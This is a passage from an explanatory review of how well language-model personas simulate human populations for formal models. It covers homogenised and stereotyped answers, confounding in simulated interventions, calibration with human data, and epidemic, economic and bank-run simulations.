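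The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. If an answer has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose 60% of real people answer yes to a question, and the model answers yes 98% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1.4 only reduces this to 94%, and reaching 60% would take a temperature of about 9.6. Text becomes incoherent well before that. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was already incoherent at 1.4, where its word choice was more varied than people's but its meaning was not. A modeller could avoid this by raising the temperature only for a one-word answer, but the right setting would differ between questions, and finding it would require human data.

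More detailed personas have had mixed results. One simulation in Wu's review gave about a million social media users personas that combined demographics, personality and real data, but it still showed too little variance. Personas based on Park's two-hour interviews did better: the simulated people agreed more often with the people they were based on than with a generic simulation.

Zhong and colleagues tried a different format. They replaced the demographic profile with a conversation in which the person asks for career or investment advice. GPT-5.1's score for closeness to the group fell from 81% to 32%, below the level for real people. However, the correlation between simulated and real answers also fell, from 0.61 to 0.54 or 0.57, depending on the topic. With no information about the person at all, it was 0.58. The answers had moved away from the group's typical ones without getting closer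 to the individual's. This may be because another language model had written the conversations from the same demographic details, so they contained little new information about the real person. (In a smaller test with 80 real conversations, three of four models also moved away from the group's typical answers.)

A modeller who wants a wide range of responses but doesn't need an accurate population can do without demographic labels. Wang and colleagues compared these labels with short descriptions of invented people, covering things like pets and favourite meals. The descriptions produced the widest range of answers on most of the models.

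The third remedy is to have the model give the probability of each answer instead of answering as the person. A program then draws answers from those probabilities. Chen and colleagues found that this greatly improved the overall mix of answers. On the US questions, the mismatch fell from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones.

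Caricature did not reliably decrease. Chen's stereotyping index is the simulated η² minus the real η². Its median fell from 0.136 to 0.054 for Llama 3.3 70B on the international questions, but rose from 0.081 to 0.104 for Sonnet on the US questions. A model can match the national distribution of answers and still assign those answers to the wrong people. Smaller models also had trouble with the format, and Llama 3.1 8B gave unusable replies to 85% of the international questions.

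Even so, this is the most promising of the three for a formal model, because a modeller can see the probabilities and compare them with data or correct them. But if each person answers several questions, drawing every answer separately also loses the connections between them, so someone might strongly support a curfew in one answer and refuse to obey any curfew in the next.

### A crowd with the right average

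A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much a lack of variety can matter. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they will join. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, then the person with threshold 1 joins. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join.

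Now suppose a simulation homogenises the crowd, so that the thresholds run only from 40 to 59, with five people at each. The average is still 49.5, but nobody is willing to start, so nobody joins.

Caricature can also change the outcome. Suppose the crowd consists of 50 young people and 50 old people whose real thresholds overlap, and the simulation makes all the young people bold and all the old people cautious. The last two rows of the table show two versions of this, again with five people at each threshold:

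| Thresholds | Average | Standard deviation | People who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 (real crowd) | 49.5 | 28.9 | 100 |
| 40 to 59 | 49.5 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 16 to 25 (young), 74 to 83 (old) | 49.5 | 29.1 | 0 |
| 0 to 9 (young), 90 to 99 (old) | 49.5 | 45.1 | 50 |

In the third row, the average and standard deviation are both almost exactly right, but no protest occurs. A modeller who checked only those two numbers would accept the simulated crowd. In the fourth row, every young person joins and every old person stays at home, so the simulation predicts a conflict between generations that the real crowd does not have.

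The homogenised crowd is calmer than the real one only up to a point. If 39 outsiders start protesting, nobody joins them. If 40 do, the five people with a threshold of 40 join, which is enough to bring in the next few, and soon all 100 are protesting. A simulation like this could make a government think it is safe when one more protester would set off the whole crowd.

Real crowds can be fragile too. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the original protest would stop at one person, although the average threshold would rise by only 0.01. No survey could measure thresholds that precisely. The modeller therefore has to simulate many plausible crowds, each with a realistic spread of thresholds, and report the range of outcomes.

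Some formal models are less sensitive than this. In Schelling's housing model, segregation appears even when everyone has the same preferences. Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether the research question would still make sense if every simulated person were replaced by the average one. It might if the question is which way average opinion moves, but not if it is about a protest, a bank run or anything else that depends on who acts first.

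Some modellers avoid the problem by using language models only where variety matters less. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate a market for AI systems in which language models play institutions such as developers, investors and a regulator. Citing Wu's review, they keep the consumers rule-based and divide them into 51 segments that differ in needs, trust in published test scores and willingness to switch products. This lets them set the differences between consumers directly, although they had to choose the weights for consumers' needs by hand.

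## Predicting the effect of an intervention

A simulated population can have realistic averages and a realistic spread and still respond wrongly to an intervention. Language models are prone to this error because they learn mostly from observational data, in which nobody held other factors constant.

### Observing a price and setting one

Suppose a seaside hotel charges either $100 or $200 a night. Half of the year is high season, when it charges $200 on 90% of nights. In low season it charges $200 on 10% of nights. At $200, the hotel fills up on 80% of high-season nights and 10% of low-season nights. At $100, it fills up on 95% of high-season nights and 30% of low-season nights.

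| How often the hotel is full | $100 | $200 |
|---|---|---|
| On nights when it happened to charge this price | 36.5% | 73% |
| If the manager charged this price all year | 62.5% | 45% |

In the hotel's records, dearer rooms go with more guests, because most of the $200 nights fell in high season. But a manager who took this as advice and charged $200 all year would lose guests. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference by writing "do" in front of a variable that somebody sets:

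P(full | price) = Σ P(full | price, season) · P(season | price)

P(full | do(price)) = Σ P(full | price, season) · P(season)

Both sums run over the two seasons, and only the last term differs. Someone who observes a high price learns that it is probably summer, but setting a high price doesn't change the season.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same pair of formulas to simulated people, replacing the season with everything about a person that the persona leaves out. For example, a language model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach uses technical language and the other keeps things general. To make the conversation coherent, the model may turn the man into a serious athlete with the technical coach and someone less active with the other. If he then rates one coach higher, that coach may be better, or the model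 may have made the man easier to please in that conversation.

A language model fills in the client after reading what the coach said, so the coach's words can change how fit the client was to begin with. This can't happen in a randomised experiment on people, because participants' starting fitness is set before the experiment begins and random assignment gives both coaches similar clients. A human submodel can therefore predict the effect of an intervention only if the intervention leaves the simulated person's past and character alone and changes the person's actions by the right amount.

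### Gui and Toubia's groceries

Gui and Toubia (2023) demonstrated the problem in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* with a shopping experiment, which they expanded in a 2025 revision. They chose 40 products, such as Coca-Cola, cat food and toilet paper, and gave each one 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price. They then had GPT-4o mini fill in blanks about the rest of the scene. As the current price rose, so did the price the simulated shopper had paid last time, the price of a competing brand and the number of days until the product expired.

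The change in the past price is the clearest mistake, since a shop's actions today can't change what a customer paid last month. The change in the competing brand's price is less obviously a mistake, because a real person who sees an expensive carton of milk in a survey might also suppose that other brands cost more.

Gui and Toubia next had the model decide whether to buy, 50 times for each product and price, and asked 991 people nearly the same question. As the price rose, demand fell among the people, but among the simulated shoppers it rose at first and then fell, even when prices of zero were excluded. In a formal model with these shoppers, a shop could lose customers by cutting its prices.

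Gui and Toubia trace this to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $5. Do you buy it?" could describe a product that happens to cost $5 or one whose price an experimenter has set at $5. The correct answers differ, but the prompt is the same, so a language model that answers one question correctly must get the other wrong. They prove this for any language model, however capable. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show which question a model will get wrong. A model that always treated the price as set by an experimenter would be very well suited to simulating interventions.

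### Adding detail or describing the experiment

Adding detail to the prompt leaves the model less to fill in, but doesn't necessarily make its simulated shoppers realistic. When Gui and Toubia gave the shoppers demographic details, the demand curve improved but was still wrong. They then told simulated Coca-Cola customers that a competing brand cost $8.26. The customers bought the Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than that, and never when it cost more. Stating the competing price fixed its value, but also made the customers decide on that comparison alone, whereas many real shoppers don't know what the other brand costs or don't care.

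A statistician adjusts for age or income after people have made their choices, so the adjustment cannot affect those choices. In a simulation, these details go into the prompt beforehand and become part of what the simulated person responds to.

Gui and Toubia measured this on a second group of people, who had answered many questions about themselves. With 14 demographic details in the persona, the simulated share of buyers was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. Adding more details, such as scores for risk aversion, financial literacy and environmental attitudes, mostly made the error larger, and with 25 details in all it was back up to 20.3 points. The researchers needed the human answers to see that they should have stopped after the spending score.

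The paper's own remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt, which says that the price is random, gives its range, and adds that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the others. This reduced the error for every GPT model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 53.2 points to 39.7. Both figures are very poor. Predicting that half of customers would buy, whatever the product or price, could never be off by more than 50 points.

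The new prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts what customers do. Some of the improvement may come from this new role and not from the description of the experiment. Either role is acceptable in a formal model, which only needs a probability for each action. The description is harder to transfer, because the price in a simulated market results from what the other agents did and not from a random draw. The price may then carry real information about competitors, and the modeller has to decide which of the things a price might reveal should reach the customer.

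Describing the experiment in the prompt also reduced the error of a fine-tuned model. Gui and Toubia trained GPT-4o mini on human answers about three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The error was 13.4 points with the usual prompt and 11.3 with the description. They then added 10,000 Amazon purchases to the training data. These records contain no cases of people deciding not to buy, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a price. The error rose to 23.3 points with the usual prompt but only to 12.0 with the description, presumably because the model could distinguish the two kinds of data.

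Lin and colleagues propose a test for this problem that needs no human data. After the treatment, the modeller asks the simulated person about something the treatment cannot have changed, such as their race or citizenship. If the answers differ between conditions, the model has simulated different people. They tried this with leading statements before a political question, and with an AI agent that praised or criticised a book or film. The answers differed substantially for most of the models.

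A little of this difference is due to chance. The researchers ran each persona 30 times per condition, and for a characteristic that is equally likely to be present or absent, two sets of 30 answers differ by about 10 percentage points on average even if nothing has changed. The questions about party and ideology are also less convincing than the one about race, since a leading statement might affect how real people describe their politics. In the film experiment, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little difference. The researchers suggest that these models are worse at inferring unstated facts from context. If so, the problem could grow as models improve.

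They also tried adding details a few at a time. In the political survey, adding region, income, education and marital status made the two simulated groups less alike for several models. Adding details directly relevant to the question made them more alike. Gui and Toubia's spending score fits this pattern. But the check only shows whether the two groups are similar, and even identical simulated groups could respond differently from real people.

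### Simulated people in a causal graph

*Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) puts simulated people inside a structural causal model. This is a small, readable formal model that consists of a diagram of variables, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and an equation for how each effect depends on its causes.

They gave their program only the phrase "two people bargaining over a mug". Using GPT-4, the program chose an outcome, whether the buyer and seller agree on a price, and three possible causes. These were the buyer's budget, the lowest price the seller would accept, and how attached the seller was to the mug. The program picked nine budgets and nine minimum prices between $3 and $25, and five levels of attachment from none to extreme. It then ran a conversation for each of the 9 × 9 × 5 = 405 combinations and fitted this equation to the results:

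P(deal) = c + 0.037 · budget − 0.035 · minimum price − 0.025 · attachment

About half of the conversations ended in a deal. Each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the chance of a deal by 3.7 percentage points, and each extra dollar on the seller's minimum lowered it by 3.5 points. One more step of attachment lowered it by 2.5 points, which was barely statistically significant.

Because the program set the three causes in every combination, no hidden factor can have influenced both the budget and the deal. The coefficients are therefore unbiased estimates of each input's effect in the simulation. Manning and colleagues show that an analyst without the graph could easily go wrong. In their experiment, the budget and the minimum price both affected how long the conversation lasted. When the researchers added the deal to the equation as another cause of length, both effects seemed to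 disappear, because the deal and the length depend on each other.

The guarantee applies only to changing the words of the prompt. If GPT-4 simulates a student when the budget is $3 and a collector when it is $25, the arrow from budget to deal includes the effect of swapping a student for a collector. Randomising the budget can't separate that effect from the effect of the budget itself, because GPT-4 fills in the buyer based on the randomised budget.

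The graph also doesn't guarantee that the equation has the right form. For an average seller with a minimum of $3 and a buyer with $25, the fitted equation gives a 129% chance of a deal. If the seller's minimum is $25 and the buyer has $3, it gives −29%. A straight line describes bargaining poorly because an extra dollar matters most when the buyer's budget is close to the seller's minimum price.

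Finally, no people took part, so the graph does not show that people would behave this way. It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. A program that simply recorded a deal whenever the budget was at least as high as the seller's minimum would miss only the small effect of attachment. Run on the same 405 combinations, it would record deals in 56% of cases, and a straight-line fit would give effects of +4.0 and −4.0 points per dollar.

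When asked directly to predict the results of Manning and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4 guessed the direction of 10 of the 12 effects correctly across four scenarios, but its guesses were on average 13 times too large. Running the simulations therefore produced information that asking directly did not, but this does not show that the information is about people. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) states that such experiments tend to recover the effect on the language model's answers, which may differ from the effect on a human population.

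### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

For most interventions, nobody knows the true effect, so researchers check simulated people by their response realism, which is how closely their answers resemble human ones within a single condition. They hope that a population that is realistic in this sense will also react realistically to an intervention. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests this by measuring both response realism and the accuracy of predicted effects on the same simulated people.

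They used a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The original researchers had assigned people at random to one of 11 interventions or to none. One intervention told people that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are the main cause of global warming, and another asked them to write a letter from their future self. The three outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action. To measure action, the researchers gave participants a tedious task and had up to eight trees planted in return for their work.

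Li and Ji simulated every participant with three small models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The persona included the participant's age, country, education, possessions and politics. For comparison, they fitted two ordinary regressions to the human data, using the same kind of background information. All outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Average error | Regressions | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku |
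|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual responses | 23.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| Treatment effects | 4.3 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| – on belief | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| – on policy support | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| – on action | 7.1 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 8.4 |

On individual responses, the language models' errors were 1.07 times those of the regressions. On treatment effects, they were 2.10 times as large.

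The two results are compatible because they depend on errors in different ways:

simulated effect − real effect = average error with the treatment − average error without it

If a simulation rates everyone 20 points too high, the errors cancel and it still predicts the effect exactly. But if it is right on average without the treatment and 8 points too high with it, its predicted effect is wrong by 8 points. That mistake barely changes the size of the errors in individual responses. If those errors follow a bell curve centered on zero and average 24 points in size, adding 8 points to every treated person's simulated answer raises the average error in the treated group only to about 25 points.

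How bad a ratio of 2.10 is depends on how the regressions were fitted, and the paper describes this in two ways. In the methods section, Li and Ji write that they fitted a separate regression for each condition. If so, the regressions used data from real people who had received the intervention, which nobody has for a new intervention. In a supplementary note, they write instead that they pooled all the conditions. Those regressions would predict almost no effect from any intervention, so the language models' error would be about twice that of simply predicting no effect. The human benchmark is also noisy. Each country had only about 80 people per condition on average, so part of every error in the table comes from noise in the measured human effects.

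More worryingly, choosing the prompt that gives the most realistic responses can make the predicted treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared several prompts on 5,093 people who had received no intervention, as a modeller would have to do before trying a new intervention. The prompt that gave the most realistic responses included the real answers of six similar people. In the full experiment, it again gave the lowest response error for all three models, but it increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine cases (three models times three outcomes). For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. This is surprising because the six people came from the same condition as the person being simulated, so the prompt for a treated person contained the real answers of other treated people.

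Another prompt had the model work through a psychological theory in which people's values shape their beliefs, their beliefs shape their sense of obligation, and obligation leads to action. This prompt didn't consistently improve the responses, but it reduced the effect error in eight of nine cases, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. A modeller who chose prompts by how realistic the responses were would have rejected the one that predicted the effect more accurately.

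Even that prompt seems to have produced its results partly for the wrong reasons. Among real participants, belief in climate change and planting trees were hardly related, with a correlation of 0.11. In GPT-4o mini's simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the six examples and 0.75 with the theory. If simulated people in a formal model act on their beliefs this much more consistently than real people, a government in that model could cut emissions just by persuading them that climate change is real.

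Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite, for example by attributing warming to natural cycles. GPT-4o mini's predicted effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but its predicted effects on action followed no clear pattern. They tried to fix this by stating in the prompt that views and everyday behaviour are distinct, but the errors in the predicted effect on action grew by 2 to 3 points.

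A modeller also could not use the realism of the responses to tell which countries' predicted effects to trust. Across countries, the rank correlation between error in the responses and error in the effects was 0.10. For GPT-4o mini, only Chile, China and Portugal were among both the ten countries with the most realistic responses and the ten with the most accurate effects.

Li and Ji repeated the comparison on two more climate experiments, and the results were more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. In one, with 5,948 people in 12 countries, the six examples reduced both kinds of error. The theory prompt produced the least realistic responses but by far the most accurate effects, with an error of 4.3 points compared with 26.5 for the basic prompt. In the other, with 14,837 people in 27 countries, the three prompts differed little. In both experiments, though, the prompt with the most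 realistic responses was not the one with the most accurate effects.

All three experiments are about climate change, and all three models are small and old, so the size of the errors may not carry over to current models. The high correlations that Hewitt's group found do not contradict these results, because correlation does not measure the size of the effects. The arithmetic that makes response realism weak evidence applies to any model whose errors on individuals are much larger than the effect it is meant to predict.

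### Correcting a simulation with human data

Hullman and colleagues call the usual way of justifying simulations heuristic validation. Researchers show that simulated people match real ones in one setting and then rely on them in a related one. This is safe only if the test questions were not in the model's training data and the model's remaining errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. High accuracy does not ensure that the errors are unrelated. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a language model labelled data with 90% accuracy. Because the errors were not random, an analysis based on the labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Checking whether errors are random requires human data, and a researcher with enough of it would hardly need the simulation.

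The alternative is statistical calibration, which uses a small human sample to measure the simulation's error and subtract it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a leading method of the same name, which gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how good the predictions are.

Suppose a city wants to know how many residents would stay at home if asked. In a simulation of 10,000 residents, 60% say they would. The city also asks 100 real residents, chosen at random, and simulates those same 100 people. Of the real people, 46% say yes, and of their simulated versions, 58%. The simulation is therefore about 12 points too high, and the corrected estimate is

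0.60 + (0.46 − 0.58) = 0.48

The 46% from the real residents was already an unbiased estimate, so the benefit is greater precision. Suppose the simulated and human answers differ in 20 of the 100 cases. To produce a gap of 12, the simulated answer must be yes for 16 people who said no, and no for 4 who said yes. The human answer minus the simulated one is then −1 for 16 people, +1 for 4 and 0 for the other 80, which has a variance of 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186. The human answers alone have a variance of 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248. Dividing each variance by 100, and adding a tiny amount to the first for the randomness in the 10,000 simulated answers, gives 0.00188 for the corrected estimate and 0.00248 for the humans alone. The corrected estimate is therefore about as precise as a survey of 132 people.

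Simulating a million residents would raise this only to 134, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 comparisons. A worse simulation, one that disagreed with 40 of the 100 people, would make the estimate only as precise as a survey of 64 people, so the city would do better to ignore the simulation.

A later version of the method prevents this by giving the simulation a weight λ:

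estimate = human average − λ · (simulated average for the 100 − simulated average for the 10,000)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. In the example with 20 disagreements, the best λ is about 0.62. The estimate is then 0.47, and it is as precise as one from about 160 people. With 40 disagreements, the best λ is about 0.22, and the simulation adds the equivalent of only five people.

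*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for how much a simulation can reduce the number of participants a study needs. If the simulation explains a share R² of the variation in people's answers, the study needs roughly that share fewer participants. In practice the share has been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 simulated ones and reached the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of at most about 13%. Another study, on two large social surveys, gained up to 14%. Better models should help, but none can predict the part of people's answers that varies from one occasion to the next.

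A formal model needs corrected answers for individual simulated residents as well as a corrected average, because each resident has to act. Hullman's group describes a version of calibration that could help. It fits a second model to the simulation's errors, which may depend on the person and the situation, and subtracts the predicted error from each simulated answer. A modeller could write that correction as a readable equation alongside the language model, but only human data can show whether it still holds in a new situation.

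### Interventions that nobody has tried

To correct a simulated treatment effect, researchers need data from real people in both conditions. They correct the simulated average for each condition, then subtract one from the other. If the intervention is new, nobody has received it yet, so researchers can't correct the average for the treatment condition.

Applying a correction measured on people who have not had the treatment to both the treated and untreated figures does not change the estimated effect. Suppose the mayor plans a televised appeal, and in the simulation it raises the share who stay at home from 60% to 75%. Subtracting the known error of 12 points from both figures gives 48% and 63%, so the estimated effect is still 15 points. Using the same correction for both figures assumes that the simulation is equally wrong with and without the appeal, an assumption that failed in Li and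 Ji's experiments.

The city could first show the appeal to 100 other residents. If the simulation were as accurate for them as for the first 100, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would extend about 12 points either way. This pilot could distinguish an effect of 15 points from no effect, but not an effect of 5 points from one of 10. The city also could not run such a pilot for closing every school or for an economic shock.

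If no pilot is possible, Li and Ji suggest calibrating the simulation on past experiments with similar interventions. Hullman and colleagues describe a stricter version, which Manning and Horton used in 2025. The researcher lists every situation of interest, for example 1,000 appeals that differ in speaker, wording and length, and then tests a random sample of them, perhaps 50, on people. Because the sample is random, the simulation's accuracy on those 50 is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, including the 950 untested appeals. This holds even if the model memorised some of the situations. But the estimate is an average over the list, so the mayor still wouldn't know whether the simulation is wrong about the appeal she chose.

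## Simulations that put language-model people inside a formal model

Inside a formal model, each decision a simulated person makes affects the next round, unlike a survey answer, which affects nothing else. Errors can therefore grow or cancel each other out, and testing the simulated people alone does not show which will happen.

### An epidemic in Dewberry Hollow

*Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues, 2023) describes an early model of this kind, set in an invented town of 100 residents called Dewberry Hollow. Fixed rules govern the virus. A resident who goes out meets five others that day, and each meeting between an infected and a susceptible resident has a 0.1 probability of passing on the virus. An infection lasts six days, so the first cases infect about 5 × 0.1 × 6 = 3 others each. Symptoms start on the third day with a light cough.

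Each day, GPT-3.5 decides whether each resident should stay at home all day. The prompt includes the resident's name, age, personality traits and job, any symptoms and, in the full version, the share of the town that the newspaper reports as newly infected. GPT-3.5 is also asked to explain its decision, but the program uses only the yes or no.

The researchers ran three versions of the model ten times each. Residents who knew nothing about the virus kept going out until almost everyone had caught it, as in a standard epidemic model with constant behaviour. When residents knew their own symptoms, many of the sick stayed at home and the peak was lower. When they also read the newspaper, they stayed in as cases rose, fewer of them caught the virus, and the epidemic lasted about twice as long. In a town of 1,000, the most contagious virus caused a single wave and less contagious ones caused several.

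The share of residents going out fell roughly exponentially as reported cases rose, much like the formula that Pant's group fitted to real deaths, although nobody had written a rule to make residents cautious. Williams and colleagues found this consistent with studies of real behaviour, but did not test the model on data from a particular epidemic. In their regressions, a light cough kept residents at home slightly more often than a fever and a cough did, which looks wrong.

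The paper doesn't compare its simulated residents with a rule-based alternative, but *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) provides one. It gave a DeepSeek model the same prompt 462 times and fitted a logit model to the answers, in which the chance of staying at home depends on symptoms, the share of new cases and the square of that share. When this equation replaced the residents in an ordinary epidemic model, the peak was one seventh as high and the epidemic lasted about twice as long as when people did not react to the epidemic. The model also produced one wave for a very contagious virus and several for a less contagious one. A short equation with only its coefficients taken from the language model was therefore enough to reproduce the main published patterns.

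Those coefficients depend on the wording of the prompt. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, changed one phrase at a time and ran each version five times. Changing "knows about" the virus to "is aware of" it made no detectable difference, and neither did changing the residents' names. Changing "knows about" to "learns about" lowered the share of residents going out by about 10 percentage points at the same level of infection.

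They also changed a sentence about money. The original prompt says that the resident goes to work to support themselves, and the new one says that the resident goes to work despite already having enough savings. The researchers expected these residents to stay at home more, but they went out more, by about 9 points. The researchers suggest that the model took them for people who enjoy their work, which is a reasonable reading of the sentence. As in Gui and Toubia's grocery example, changing a fact about the situation also changed the kind of person the model simulated. This result would mislead a modeller who used the sentence to test the effect of sick pay, because it would suggest that sick pay increases the spread of the virus.

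*Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation with the same title as the original paper, used this framework to compare 21 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In most configurations, a resident's characteristics shifted the decision in the same direction, but the size of the shift varied several-fold. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how its residents would behave as a group.

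### A small economy with a central bank

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) simulates 100 households over 20 years. Each month, GPT-3.5 receives a prompt with a household's job, expected wage, savings and taxes, as well as current prices and the interest rate. It returns two numbers between 0 and 1 in a fixed format. The first is the probability that the household works that month, which the program uses to decide at random whether it does. The second is the share of its money that the household wants to spend.

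Equations do the rest. A household that works produces 168 hours' worth of goods and pays income tax at the 2018 US federal rates, and the government divides the revenue equally among all households. If households want to buy D goods and the stock is G, the imbalance is

φ = (D − G) / max(D, G)

With a demand of 120 and a stock of 100, φ is 0.167. The price then rises by a random percentage between zero and a tenth of φ, here at most 1.7%. Wages follow the same rule with half the maximum. Once a year, the central bank sets the interest rate by a Taylor rule, a standard formula that raises the rate when inflation is high and lowers it when unemployment is high:

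r = max(0.01 + 0.02 + 0.5 · (π − 0.02) + 0.5 · (0.04 − u), 0)

If inflation π is 4% and unemployment u is 6%, the two adjustments cancel and the rate is 3%.

For comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the language model with decision rules from two older economic simulations, with a mixture of the two, and with agents trained by trial and error to maximise their own utility. With the language model, inflation stayed between −5% and 5% after the third year, and unemployment mostly between 2% and 12%. The rule-based economies fluctuated much more, with inflation sometimes above 20%, and the trained agents produced unemployment of about 46%. Only the language-model households reproduced the Phillips curve, the tendency of wages to grow more slowly when unemployment is high. Their correlation between unemployment and wage growth was −0.62, while a rule-based version produced a positive correlation.

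The wrong sign comes from the equations. When fewer households work, the economy makes fewer goods, and the shortage pushes wages up. Unemployment and wage growth therefore rise together unless households also cut their spending. The GPT-3.5 households did cut their spending, and Li and colleagues attribute the result to this. A rule-based household could do the same with one more term in its spending rule. The comparison also put the older rules at a disadvantage, since they partly reproduce such patterns in the more complex simulations they were designed for.

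In this economy, a household is "unemployed" if it chose not to work. There are no firms, so nobody loses a job, yet the household is told in its next prompt that it "became unemployed".

To simulate the pandemic, the researchers added a sentence to the prompts from March 2020 onwards saying that the government had declared a national emergency over COVID-19. Unemployment jumped, as it did in reality, though by a different amount. GPT-3.5's training data included 2020, so the model may have been recalling the jump as much as predicting it. Unemployment was still unusually high after 2021. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of government support in the simulation, but another possible cause is that the sentence about the emergency seems to have stayed in the prompts.

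*Shachi* (2025) reran the simulated economy with several other language models. Output, unemployment, inflation and inequality moved visibly with all of them, but the patterns differed from model to model.

### Millions of people from a few types

Simulating 50 days in a town of 100 people cost about $2 and took over two hours in June 2023, according to Williams and Hosseinichimeh. The simulation required 5,000 decisions, one per person per day. At the same cost per decision, simulating a city of eight million for 50 days would require 400 million decisions and cost about $160,000.

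*On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) needs far fewer language-model calls because it asks about types of people, or archetypes, instead of individuals. Everyone of the same type shares the language model's answer. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) explains that this keeps the software, AgentTorch, from simulating the same behaviour repeatedly. Chopra and colleagues used AgentTorch to simulate millions of New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic, with archetypes to model whether people isolated and whether they worked.

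The saving erases differences between people of the same type. Suppose an archetype with a million members has a 30% chance of staying at home each day. On any given day about 300,000 of them stay at home, which may match mobile phone data perfectly. But if the program makes a new draw for each person each day, only about six people in the million will stay at home ten days running. In the real city, the 300,000 may be mostly the same people each day, such as those who can work from home, and the virus seldom reaches them. The simulation would then have the right number of people on the streets every day but still infect too many overall. A modeller could give each resident a lasting habit, but would need a source for it other than the archetype.

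### A bank run with simulated depositors

Rajan and Ruaño modelled the bank runs of March 2023 with three banks of 50 depositors each: Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), First Republic and a safer regional bank. In every round, GPT-4.1 mini decides whether a depositor withdraws all their money or leaves it, and can also write a short social media post that the depositor's contacts read in the next round. The program counts any reply other than "withdraw" or "stay" as "stay", so invalid replies can only slow a bank run.

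A bank pays withdrawals from its cash first and then sells long-term assets at a loss. If SVB owes $10 and has $7.50 in cash, it has to raise another $2.50. Its assets fetch 85 cents on the dollar, so it must sell $2.94 worth. A bank can process withdrawals of at most 10% of its original deposits per round. Depositors also see an index of the bank's risk of default, which depends on the share w of depositors who withdraw:

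risk(t+1) = risk(t) + 0.15 · w − 0.01 · (1 − w)

Apart from random shocks and scripted events, the index rises whenever more than one depositor in 16 withdraws. A bank fails if it cannot pay, or if total withdrawals reach 25% of deposits at SVB, 35% at First Republic or 40% at the regional bank.

The researchers based the network of contacts on Twitter activity during the crisis, when a few accounts attracted most of the attention. They set the overlap between SVB and First Republic at 5% and between SVB and the regional bank at 0.1%, which is almost no connection for banks this small.

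In the main run with the language model, SVB failed after losing 30% of its deposits and First Republic after losing 40%, while the regional bank lost 6% and survived. The real SVB lost about 24% on the day before it closed, and First Republic failed several weeks later. The model got the order right, but the modellers had scripted part of SVB's decline and nearly isolated the regional bank, so it could hardly have produced a different order.

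The more informative result is about how the panic reaches First Republic. Rajan and Ruaño switched the connections on and off, with 20 runs for each combination:

| Active connections | Runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| News of SVB's trouble | 1 |
| Contacts within each bank | 1 |
| Depositors shared between banks | 4 |
| Shared depositors and contacts | 13 |
| All three | 17 |

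Depositors who use both banks carry the panic from one to the other, and their contacts then spread it. The increase from 13 to 17 could be due to chance, but the earlier increase to 13 is too large for that. First Republic survived in most runs when the strength of the news effect was below about 0.10, and failed in most runs when it was higher.

A rule-based version gave the same tipping point and the same order of failures, with slightly fewer withdrawals. Its logistic rule combines the bank's condition, the posts and recent withdrawals. Rajan and Ruaño conclude that the result comes from the structure of the model, and that the language model mainly adds variety and readable posts. A simpler explanation for the agreement may be that the language model's prompt includes the same three inputs as the logistic rule. Under the prompt's instructions, a depositor is more likely to withdraw if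 the risk is high, if neighbours are worried, or if many people withdrew in the last round.

They also compared the simulated depositors with people in a laboratory experiment. As one bank became more fragile, the simulated depositors moved to the safer one, as people had, but made fewer unusual choices than people did.

### How much the rules of the market matter

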